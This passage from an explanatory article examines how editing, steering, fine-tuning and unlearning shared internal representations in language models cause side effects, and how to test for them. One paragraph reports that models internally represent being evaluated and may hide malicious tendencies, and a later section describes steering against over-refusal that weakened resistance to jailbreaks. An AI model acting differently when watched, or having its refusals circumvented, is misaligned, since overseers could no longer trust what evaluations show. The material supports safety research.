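# Side effects of changing internal representations that many computations in a language model share

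## Shared representations and the ways of changing them

A large language model produces text by passing lists of numbers through a long series of computations. Some patterns in these numbers represent things such as the country a question is about or the tone a reply should take. These patterns are called internal representations, and many later computations often use the same one. Changing a representation to correct one behaviour therefore also changes the input to everything else that depends on it.

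Some of the resulting changes are welcome. If an engineer changes a model so that it places a company's head office in Rome instead of Oslo, the model should also give Italy as the country of that office. This is an entailed change, one that must follow for the intended change to be consistent. A side effect is a change in behaviour or knowledge that nobody intended and that the intended change does not entail. For instance, the model might also start placing the company's Norwegian competitors in Rome. A side effect that makes the model worse, as this one does, is collateral damage. Other side effects, such as a slight shift in the length of answers, are harmless.

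### Inside the model

A language model splits its input into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the sequence it keeps a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the residual stream. The model's layers, its successive stages of computation, each read from the residual stream and add their results to it. The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the stream as a shared memory for this reason. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, it has changed so much that a fixed matrix can turn it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token.

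Engineers can change a model's weights or its activations. Weights are the numbers learned during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. An activation is the vector that a layer produces as the model processes an input, so it depends on the prompt.

An activation with two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the geometry carries over. A direction is a vector in that space along which one property varies, such as formality: move the activation one way and the text becomes more formal, move it the other way and it becomes less so. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is roughly a sum of such directions,

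h ≈ f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + …,

where w_j is the direction for property (or "feature") j and f_j is how strongly that feature is present. It is a useful approximation with known exceptions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, describe models in which the days of the week lie on a circle, and a circle needs two dimensions.

To test whether activations carry a property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there in readable form, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also do poorly when the information is there. Shi and colleagues give a small example in which two features, each either on (1) or off (0), share one number, h = f_1 − f_2. The rule "positive means the first is on, negative means the second is on"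 fails only when both are on, which almost never happens if the features are rare. Yet the best linear probe recovers just half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

That example is also a case of superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. If three directions of length 1 are spread evenly, 120 degrees apart, the inner product of any two is −0.5. A linear readout along the first direction then gives −0.5 when only the second feature is present, at strength 1. No arrangement removes the overlap, because for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared inner products over all ordered pairs of different directions add up to at least d(d − m)/m. For three directions in a plane this minimum is 1.5, which the even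 spread reaches.

### The interventions and their uses

An intervention is any deliberate change to weights or activations meant to alter what the model knows or does. Four kinds matter most here.

Editing a fact changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. Steering adds a vector, called the steering vector, to the activations while the model runs, and leaves the weights unchanged. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) computes this vector in the usual way, as the difference between the average activations on prompts that express a behaviour and on prompts that suppress it. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples and can adjust all or some of the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that takes less compute, freezes the original weight matrices and trains a much smaller correction to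 them. Unlearning makes a trained model lose chosen knowledge without retraining it from the start. It uses a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which performance should not drop.

People who align models want this kind of precision. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) gives "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" as the working definition of alignment in much current safety research, and lists model editing among the methods for making specific, precise changes to a system. A developer whose assistant helps with dangerous chemistry would want to stop that without affecting its help with chemistry homework. Steering is also attractive because it needs neither retraining nor a new prompt.

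Researchers also change representations to test models. Anthropic's researchers found that their models have internal representations of being evaluated, and removing these could reveal hidden malicious tendencies. But if other computations use the same representations, some of the behaviour that appears may come from the removal itself rather than from a hidden tendency.

These methods are implemented differently but have a common form at the level of activations. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning of selected weights, LoRA and steering as adding a change to the activation that a layer produces. A steering vector adds the same change for every input, while a weight change adds one that depends on the layer's input. The same algebra applies to a fact edit or an unlearning run that alters a layer's weights, so δ can stand for the change made by any of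 these methods. If an intervention alters several layers, each has its own δ.

### Readers and hubs

A reader is any later computation whose result depends on a given representation, whether it is part of the next layer or a long chain of steps that ends in the choice of a word. A hub representation is one with many readers that serve different tasks, so twenty readers that all help to choose the tense of a verb do not make a hub. A representation of a country can be a hub, since replacing the representation of France with that of China inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the model's answers about capital, language and continent together.

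In the simplest model of a reader, the reader takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Reader k has its own list of weights r_k, and its result is the inner product

y_k = r_k·h.

Adding δ to the activation h changes the value that reader k gets from r_k·h to r_k·(h + δ), a difference of r_k·δ. For a given reader, this difference depends on the size of δ and how closely δ aligns with the reader's direction r_k, but not on h.

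Suppose an activation has two numbers and three readers, a = (1, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8) and c = (0, 1). To raise reader a's output by 2, an engineer adds δ = (2, 0) to the activation.

| Reader | Calculation | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0) | 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 | 2 |
| b = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 | 1.2 |
| c = (0, 1) | 0 × 2 + 1 × 0 | 0 |

If the activation starts at (1, 1), the change raises reader a from 1 to 3, as intended. It also raises reader b from 1.4 to 2.6, an unplanned change more than half as large, and leaves reader c at 1.

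Real readers are nonlinear. A reader with a threshold, for example, may show no response to a small push and then respond sharply to a slightly larger one. But most smooth computations are nearly linear for small pushes, and r_k is then the reader's sensitivity to each number in the activation at that point. The approximation gets worse as the push grows.

### Four routes by which a change spreads

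Side effects arise most directly when two readers share a direction. Suppose the example has a fourth reader, also (1, 0), that serves another task. Reader a might control the greeting in a letter, while the new reader controls whether the letter uses contractions. Every possible δ moves both readers by the same amount, so neither a different push nor a more accurate estimate of the direction can separate them. To avoid the side effect, the engineer has to work further downstream, on one of the readers, or apply the push only to inputs where the second task does not arise. Sometimes both readers should move, and no correction is needed.

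Overlap between different directions also causes a similar symptom. Suppose the model stores formality along (1, 0) and expertise along (0.6, 0.8), and reader b is meant to read expertise. If an engineer pushes formality by 2, b reads 1.2 more expertise, although expertise has not changed. Shi and colleagues call the part of a readout that comes from other features "cross-talk". In this case a better push can help. The engineer can look for a δ that still moves reader a but is at right angles to b, though this usually disturbs a third reader.

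Two stored directions can overlap without causing cross-talk. A reader with weights (0, 1.25) also recovers expertise correctly, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, but does not respond to formality. Cross-talk depends on the angle between the push and the reader, which researchers cannot find by comparing only the stored directions.

A change to weights that two tasks share affects both tasks, even when they rarely occur in the same text. Suppose an engineer edits a layer to add (2, 0) when the incoming activation is (1, 0), by making it add twice the first incoming number to the first outgoing one. When an unrelated prompt produces the activation (0.5, 0.9), the layer now adds (1, 0), half of the edit. The engineer can address this by making the edit respond to a narrower set of inputs, placing it in weights that the other task uses less, or training the model from the start so that the two tasks share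 less. Steering avoids this particular problem, but Ong and colleagues add their vector at every token position of the prompt and the reply, so an unrelated task receives the full vector.

There is controlled evidence that such shared structure causes damage. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) use "entanglement" for the degree to which the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept share representations, processing pathways or parameters. They trained six small models on Wikipedia, separating biology from everything else to different degrees, and then applied three unlearning methods to each. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on retained text under two of the methods. Under the third, the advantage was only 1.3-fold and the error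 ranges overlapped. They acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other properties besides entanglement, but they used the same data and unlearning methods for every model, which earlier studies had not done.

Too large a δ does more general damage. Training prepares later layers for the activations that normally occur, and a large δ can carry an activation well outside that range. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA updates and direct weight updates in two models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As strength increased, the preference for the target concept at first rose steadily and then levelled off. The ability to produce coherent text on the task was greatest near zero strength and fell as strength moved away from zero in either direction. They explain this by proposing that activations leave the region where the rest of the model can decode them.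 Curves derived from this idea fit the measurements closely, but they assumed the region exists and did not map it.

The toy example shows one way this can happen. Most current models rescale an activation to a standard length before a layer reads it. If (1, 1) is rescaled to length 1, reader c gets 0.71. If δ adds 20 to the first number before rescaling, c gets 0.05, although δ itself does not change the number that c reads. Even the push of 2 lowers c's reading to 0.32 in two dimensions, but an ordinary push has a far smaller effect in thousands of dimensions. Shi and colleagues report a case from image generators, where attempts to erase a concept by multiplying its features left visible flaws in 43 to 61 percent of images, compared with 1 or 2 percent for the unmodified generators. Weaker settings left some of the concept in place. Using the features only to find the affected patches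 of the image, and then replacing those patches, worked better. In one system, this reduced the share of flawed images from 57 to 16 percent.

### Why a side effect rarely reveals its route

Reader b's shift of 1.2 has at least two possible explanations. Reader b may be meant to detect expertise, in which case the shift is cross-talk and the engineer has damaged something. Or b's task may really depend on formality, with a weight of 0.6, and on some other property stored along (0, 1), with a weight of 0.8. In that case the shift is correct, and preventing it might make the model inconsistent. The activations, the push and the measured shift are identical in both cases.

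The same difficulty arises in experiments on real models. Ong and colleagues steered three open-weight models towards around 50 behaviours each and scored the effects on a list of 67. In between a third and a half of the pairs they tested, steering towards one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other. If overlap between steering directions were the main cause, the similarity of two directions should predict the strength of these effects. The best similarity measure they tried accounted for at most 23 percent of the variation. The results do not show which route produced the rest, and they do not rule out overlap with the readers' own directions, which these measures do not capture.

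Varying the strength of the push can rule out some of the possible explanations. Under the linear model, halving δ halves every shift, so b moves by 0.6. Damage from an oversized push should shrink by a different proportion, and may vanish. Ong and colleagues used only strengths at which the text did not break down, and within that range the effects were nearly linear, so oversized pushes are an unlikely explanation for most of what they measured. Varying the strength cannot distinguish a shared direction from an overlap, because the effects are linear in both cases; distinguishing them requires knowing what the reader is for.

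## Deciding what should change, what should stay, and how to test both

When a shared representation changes, the outputs of computations that read it can shift in correct or harmful ways, so whoever changes a model has to decide which shifts they want before measuring any. One practical way is to write test questions and sort them into four groups. The first is the target question, in all its wordings, whose answer should change. The second is entailed questions, whose answers must change if the target's does. The third is close neighbours, which share a subject or a skill with the target but should keep their answers. The fourth covers everything else the model can do, from arithmetic to politeness.

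### Sorting an example by hand

Suppose Portugal moves its capital from Lisbon to Porto this year, and an engineer edits a model to match.

| Question | Answer before | Answer wanted | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Portugal? | Lisbon | Porto | Target |
| Portugal is governed from which capital city? | Lisbon | Porto | Target, reworded |
| Which river does Portugal's capital stand on? | Tagus | Douro | Entailed |
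| Is Lisbon a national capital? | Yes | No | Entailed |
| What was Portugal's capital in 1990? | Lisbon | Lisbon | Close neighbour |
| Which country is Lisbon in? | Portugal | Portugal | Close neighbour |
| What is the capital of Spain? | Madrid | Madrid | Close neighbour |
| What is 17 × 6? | 102 | 102 | Everything else |
| Where does Portugal's parliament meet? | Lisbon | ? | Borderline |

The question about 1990 is a neighbour only because the edit reflects a move. If the engineer were correcting a mistake, and Porto had been the capital all along, the question would be entailed. The wording of the edit ("the capital is Porto") is the same in both cases, so the engineer has to record which one applies.

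The question about parliament is harder because Porto and Lisbon are both reasonable answers. Parliaments usually meet in the capital, but the Dutch parliament meets in The Hague although the capital is Amsterdam. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, call this the problem of many possible worlds. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, for example, several other addresses would be possible and none would be clearly right. Expert labels do not always help. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, it should revise the probability that the species is venomous, but zoologists could reasonably disagree about the new probability. Averaging their answers can make things worse, since five experts at 10 percent and five at 90 percent give an average of 50 percent, which none of them believes. It seems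 better to decide on the wanted answer before the edit, or to score borderline questions separately.

Testers must also decide how far to follow an edit's consequences. *ThinkEval* (2025) defines an edit as "deep" to n steps if the old fact can no longer be deduced from what the model retains in n or fewer reasoning steps. An edit that makes a model give Porto as Portugal's capital fails at two steps if the model still holds that parliament meets in the capital and that parliament meets in Lisbon, because together these imply that Lisbon is the capital.

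Researchers who edit facts in language models have their own names for parts of this scheme. According to *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), they originally used three measures: reliability (the new answer to the edited prompt), generalizability (the same answer to rewordings) and locality (unchanged answers to unrelated prompts). These measures leave out questions whose answers follow from the edited fact, and a locality score can be misleadingly high if all its prompts are about topics far from that fact.

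### Spreading too little and too much

Each group needs its own score. An unedited model gets full marks on neighbours and everything else, while a model that answers "Porto" to every question gets full marks on the target. An average over all the questions could rate either model highly, depending on how many questions each group contains.

Edits often fail to change some related facts that should change and also break others that should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests five editing methods on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, using facts from the RippleEdits benchmark. On average, 62.5 percent of the related facts that should have changed did so, and 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. Methods that made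 more of the wanted changes did not always do more damage. The method that made the most wanted changes (68.2 percent) also broke the fewest facts that should have stayed the same (54.5 percent), while the runner-up (66.8 percent) broke the most (71.2 percent).

The sorting also contains errors. For their own experiments, Huang and colleagues generated related questions for each edit and audited 200 edits from each of three benchmarks. About 93 percent of the questions marked as changing and 95 percent of those marked as staying were sound, but roughly one edit in ten had at least one faulty or contradictory question among those they checked. Such errors could produce a difference of a few points between two methods.

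### General, control and robustness specificity

The same sorting works for behaviours. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) defines specificity as the extent to which steering changes only what it should, and separates three kinds. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities, the "everything else" group, stay intact. Control specificity means that closely related behaviours, the close neighbours, stay intact. Robustness specificity means that those neighbours stay intact even under harder conditions, such as a prompt written to mislead the model.

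They studied two uses of steering. The first reduces over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour to protect is refusal of harmful requests, and the hard condition is a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. The second makes a model follow the passage in its prompt when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. The behaviour to protect is answering correctly when there is no passage, and the hard condition is a passage on a similar topic that does not answer the question. For example, the question might be who won a basketball championship in 1994, while the passage gives the winner for 1996.

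Goyal and Daumé compared five methods, four of which add a vector to the activations. Difference in means is the usual way to compute a steering vector, and the linear-probe method uses a probe's weights instead. A supervised steering vector is optimised directly until the model produces the desired answers, and rank-1 representation fine-tuning combines this objective with the probe's. The fifth method, partial orthogonalization, finds one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones. It subtracts some of the overlap from the direction for mistaken refusals, then removes the resulting direction from the activations. To give the other four methods a similar chance, they added harmful requests paired with refusals to those methods' training examples.

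They ran all five on four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B. As intended, steering raised compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking requests, by 4 to 32 percentage points on the test set from the same source as the training data. It mostly preserved general abilities, except that the supervised vector on Qwen cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 62 to 33 percent.

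The safety results below are scores from 0 to 100, based on harmfulness ratings from Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful content. Each range covers the five methods.

| Model | Plain harmful requests, before | Change | With jailbreaks, before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
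| Gemma-2-2B | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

Refusal of plain harmful requests changed little in most cases, so control specificity largely held. Robustness specificity failed in all 20 combinations of model and method. Goyal and Daumé report that the larger Llama model lost 35 to 55 percent of its starting score of 55. Leaving the harmful requests out of the training examples made little difference to this pattern.

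Steering towards the passage had similar results. The share of answers that followed a contradicting passage rose by 8 to 27 points, and accuracy without a passage changed by at most 7 points. But when the passage was a distraction, accuracy fell with every method in every model. In Qwen it fell from 25 percent to between 1 and 8 percent.

Goyal and Daumé suggest a reason for the jailbreak results. When they plotted activations for the different kinds of request, harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak lay close to harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would then also make it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. The plot shows only two dimensions of the activations, so it supports this explanation but does not establish it. Their experiments also did not compare the vectors with random ones, and the results cover only one strength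 for each method and model. It is therefore unclear whether this particular direction weakened the models' defences or whether any vector of the same size would have done so.

For the Portuguese capital, a similar hard test would put a long news story about Porto in front of the question about Spain.

### When a single score hides a side effect

In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) steered models away from social stereotypes and examined which outputs became less likely. In models that had not been fine-tuned, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, but the aggregate score did not show this. Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more.

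*StereoSet* (2020), a bias test, combines two measures into a score that can mislead. Each question offers a stereotyped option, an anti-stereotyped one and an unrelated one that makes no sense. L is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible option to the unrelated one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotyped option to the anti-stereotyped one. The combined score is L × min(S, 100 − S)/50, so a model with L = 90 and S = 65 scores 90 × 35/50 = 63. If steering raises L to 100 by making the unrelated option less likely but leaves S unchanged, the score rises to 70 even though the model prefers the stereotype just as often.

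A model can also improve its score by declining to answer. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, examined BBQ, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some BBQ questions lack the information needed to answer them, and "unknown" is then correct. The bias score for these questions is

score = (share answered with a group) × (2p − 1),

where p is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. The score goes to zero if the model stops answering, whatever happens to p.

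Their figures for the religion category in Qwen2.5-7B show the problem. Steering cut the share of questions answered from 0.845 to 0.485, while the score hardly moved, from 0.075 to 0.072. Dividing the score by the share answered gives the lean towards stereotypes among actual answers, which rose from 0.089 to 0.148. Part of the rise may reflect which questions the model still answered. The score fell in all 11 categories, but on questions with enough information to answer, where the score excludes "unknown" responses, it fell in only eight. In a further test on 1,500 such questions, 20.8 percent of the answers wrongly switched to "unknown".

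In Llama-3.2-3B, however, the share answered stayed almost constant and the lean on answerable questions fell in all six categories that Li and colleagues tested. They recommend reporting the share answered next to the bias score, which would be enough to tell these cases apart.

### Controls

Testing a change at several strengths shows where side effects begin. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports results at five strengths for a vector that makes a small model rely more on the text it is given. The share of questions the model could answer from memory stayed near its original 31.6 percent at the three lower strengths, then fell to 29.8 and 28.2 percent at the two higher ones. Testing only one strength would have shown either no side effect or a clear one, depending on which strength was used.

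The same experiment included random vectors of matching size. At every strength, these shifted the model's next-token probabilities 54 to 60 percent as much as the real vector did, so much of the disturbance may have little to do with the direction's meaning. This comparison helps distinguish between the routes described in the previous section. If a random vector does as much damage as the chosen one, the vector's size is a better explanation than a shared direction.

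Random vectors can also produce the intended effect. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays in which several chosen vectors changed performance no more clearly than 20 random ones did. One random vector is not enough for comparison, because it may be unusual. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes a random vector that lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength, although the chosen vector still had much larger effects.

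"Equal size" can mean equal length or equal disturbance to the model's output. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used three kinds of control: random vectors of the same length as the real ones, vectors from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and random vectors rescaled until they disturbed the output on unrelated prompts as much as the real ones did. The real vectors moved the target behaviour by 12 points on average and none of the controls moved it much, which is good evidence that the intended effect depended on the vectors' direction.

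Raj's experiment is also a useful example of how to use fresh prompts. For seven behaviours in four models, Raj tried nine steering strengths from −2 to 2, including zero, and kept the one with the largest effect that lowered none of three standard benchmarks by more than a set limit. Raj fixed these settings before testing them on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 55 settings used a nonzero strength, and 40 of them both kept their effect and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of 24 did, although wide error margins probably explain some of those failures.

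Even the settings chosen under the 3-point limit reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the three benchmarks, by about 10 points on average. A test for side effects therefore needs questions that were not used to choose the intervention.

The form of the questions also affects the test results. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering effects under different ways of coding the answers. The average effect, standardised against random vectors, was 4.94 with the original coding and zero when the coding was reversed. A vector that passes a multiple-choice test may therefore have changed which label the model chooses more than the opinion behind it.

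Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, found side effects that appeared only in longer answers. They made ten factual edits to a Llama model, one of them involving Tirana as the capital of Albania. The model's answers to yes-or-no questions about its attitudes barely changed. But in free text, the edited model often drifted to politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, even when the prompt was about entertainers.

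To find such drift without knowing what to look for, Pope and colleagues had one language model compare paired answers from the original and changed models and propose how they differed. A second language model then had to use that description to tell the original and changed models' answers apart on new prompts. The choice of prompts still limited what they could find. They tested a model from which other researchers had removed knowledge of Harry Potter. None of 135 proposed differences were confirmed on prompts about personality and values, but about 10 of 50 were confirmed on prompts that asked for completions about particular people and things.

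### Correcting for many comparisons

A search this wide produces false positives. At the usual 5 percent level, a test gives a false positive one time in 20 when nothing has changed. Ong and colleagues used a list of 67 behaviours, so steering one leaves 66 others to check. If steering affected none of them, we would still expect 66 × 0.05 = 3.3 false positives. With independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^66, or about 97 percent.

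Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest (a p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect). With 66 tests, the smallest must be at most 0.05/66, about 0.00076, the next at most 0.05/65, and so on until one fails. The correction can change a conclusion. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steering at one of the lower strengths had apparent effects in both directions, with 95 percent intervals that excluded zero, but both corrected p-values were 0.0549, above the 0.05 cutoff.

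Pope and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict and suits a search for side effects. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/66 and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. The threshold for the tenth smallest, for example, is about 0.0076. If the tests are independent, false alarms should make up no more than 5 percent of the reported effects on average.

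Small tests already miss many real effects, and corrections make them easier to miss, so a result that is not significant is weak evidence that nothing changed. Raj, for example, used only 64 mathematics problems per setting, and in 42 of 56 settings the error range for the change in accuracy included zero, despite the average loss of 10 points.

### A reference for removed knowledge

Unlearning raises a further difficulty because it is often unclear which answers should change. After a chemist's biography is removed, for example, should the model still be able to describe the reaction named after the chemist? The ideal reference is a second model trained from scratch in the same way on the same data, minus the forget set (the data to be unlearned). If this retrained model can answer a question, it learned or inferred the answer from the remaining data, so the unlearned model should be able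 to answer it too. The retrained model's answers therefore show which test questions the unlearned model should still answer, and nobody has to judge each one.

The retrained model also provides a target score. Because it never saw the material, it would get about 25 percent of four-option questions right by guessing. An unlearned model that gets only 2 percent right still contains information about the correct answers, because it avoids them far more often than guessing would. A person who wanted the information could narrow down the answer by ruling out the options the model picks.

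Developers seldom have such a reference for a large model. Huang and colleagues call full retraining "often prohibitively expensive" even for updating old facts, and every new removal request would require another run. Developers would also need the original training data and a reliable way to find every document in the forget set. One run may not be enough, since two models trained on the same data with different random starting weights will disagree on some questions. Researchers can meet these requirements with small models. The comparison is most informative on questions close to the forget set.

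A model retrained without particular data is the right reference when the goal is to remove that data's influence, but it can be the wrong one when the goal is to remove a dangerous ability. A model trained without any recipe for a toxin might still be able to produce one from ordinary chemistry, and an unlearned model that matched it perfectly would be just as dangerous.

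## Finding out whether many computations read a representation

Test questions catch side effects only in behaviours that someone thought to test. An engineer who knew which computations read a representation would know which other behaviours to test. No existing method gives a complete list of these computations, but researchers can find a representation, change it and see which answers change. They can also measure how strongly later layers respond to it, or remove it and see which tasks fail. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did all of this, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

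### The Jacobian lens

All of these tests require a direction for the concept. Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions that make a model more likely to output a particular word, next or later in the text.

Suppose someone adds a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers. It also reaches later positions, because the model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. If δ is small, the final-layer activation at position t′ shifts by about

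(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ.

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final activation changes with one number in the earlier activation.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the activation's general effect with the particular use the model makes of it there. To isolate the general effect, Gurnee and colleagues took an average,

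J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Multiplying an activation h by J_ℓ estimates what it contributes to the final layer. The model's own output matrix, W_U, then turns the result into token scores:

scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ h),

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. This is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Each token has its own J-lens vector v, which is its row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. Apart from the rescaling, the token's score is v·h. This has the same form as the simple linear reader, r_k·h, so a J-lens vector is like the weights of an average reader whose task is to say that word.

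Because a J-lens vector averages sensitivities over prompts, it can miss a representation that many computations read in conflicting ways. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the score for "China" has sensitivities (1, 2) to them in one prompt and (1, −2) in another. The average is (1, 0). The second number drops out because its effects on the score are opposite in the two prompts, even though the model used it in both.

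Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words for each layer and position. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks high in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the model. They become meaningful at about 38 percent of the model's depth, and after about 92 percent they mainly predict the next token.

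### The J-space

A model has one J-lens vector for each token in its vocabulary, which is more than the number of dimensions in its residual stream. Only about 25 of these vectors are noticeably active at a typical position in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by adding positive multiples of a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25.

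The J-space is a union of cones, one for each permitted choice of vectors. It is not a subspace, such as a plane through the origin, because a subspace contains the sum of any two of its members. The superposition example had three directions, 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one is allowed at a time, they form a miniature J-space of three rays from the origin. The points (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87) are both in it, but their sum, (0.5, 0.87), lies halfway between two rays and is not. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) also describe the J-space as "not even a linear subspace" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited.

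To remove a representation made of J-lens vectors, an engineer has to find the vectors active at each position and remove only those. One fixed projection is enough to delete a subspace, but the J-lens vectors together span the whole residual stream, so projecting them all out would leave nothing.

The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance, but variance is a poor guide to how much a change will affect what the model says. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's vector into a J-space part, with 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. They then scaled the two parts to the same size and tried to use each to replace the chosen item with another. The J-space part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers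 in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder.

### Swapping one concept for another

A coordinate swap measures how much of each of two J-lens vectors an activation contains and exchanges the amounts. Suppose France has the vector (1, 0, 0), China has (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2.3, 0.4, 5). This activation contains 2 units of France, 0.5 units of China and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). The swap changes these amounts to 0.5 units of France and 2 of China and keeps the remainder, which gives (1.7, 1.6, 5).

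If V is the matrix with the two vectors as its columns, the amounts of each vector in the activation h are the entries of c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The new activation is h + V(σ(c) − c), where σ swaps the two entries of c.

If several computations read the same representation, swapping it for another should change all of their results, each in its own way. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with countries, months, animals and number words. For each category they wrote four kinds of question, or "functions", such as the capital, language and continent of a country. They chose four items per category, which gives 12 ordered pairs to swap, so the 16 functions produced 192 trials. In each trial they made the swap at every token position across a band of middle layers, and counted the trial as a success only if the correct answer for the new item became the model's most likely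 output.

The swap succeeded in 76 of the 192 trials. Doubling the amounts removed and added raised this to 101. The results at normal strength depended heavily on the category:

| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |

The result for countries is good evidence of a hub. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, argues that the swap could have changed at most one answer if each kind of question had relied on its own copy of the country. This is slightly overstated, because the swap covered many layers and positions and could have changed several copies at once. But those copies would have to share a direction, so pushing along it would affect all of them. An engineer might be able to separate them by making the change at fewer layers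 or positions.

The failures are harder to interpret. They mostly occurred where the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for the number words. In many failed trials, the answer for the new item appeared lower in the model's ranking. Doubling the swap's strength made some of these trials succeed, but it also makes the intervention less natural. In the example above, it would leave the activation with −1 units of France.

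In a separate arithmetic experiment, replacing intermediate results did change the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with 21 and then 42 as the intermediate results. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) the most likely answer, while replacing 42 with 63 made it 70 (63 + 7). The same number produced different answers because different operations followed it. Replacing the 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

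A swap could also succeed without any later computation reading the inserted concept. If the vector for "ant" happened to overlap with the one for "6", inserting it might supply the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this with 50 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. Swaps succeeded 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5, and swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answer. If the intermediate concept's vector had supplied the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

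Earlier work had found signs that languages share representations in a model. For example, Wendler and colleagues decoded English-like intermediate steps while a model processed text in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such a step affects the answer. They asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and replaced the English concepts "big" and "bigger" inside the model with "long" and "longer". The answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". An edit chosen using English words can therefore change what a model says in Chinese.

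### Amplification and relay heads

Swaps test one question at a time. The model's weights show more broadly, but less precisely, how strongly later parts of the model respond to a direction.

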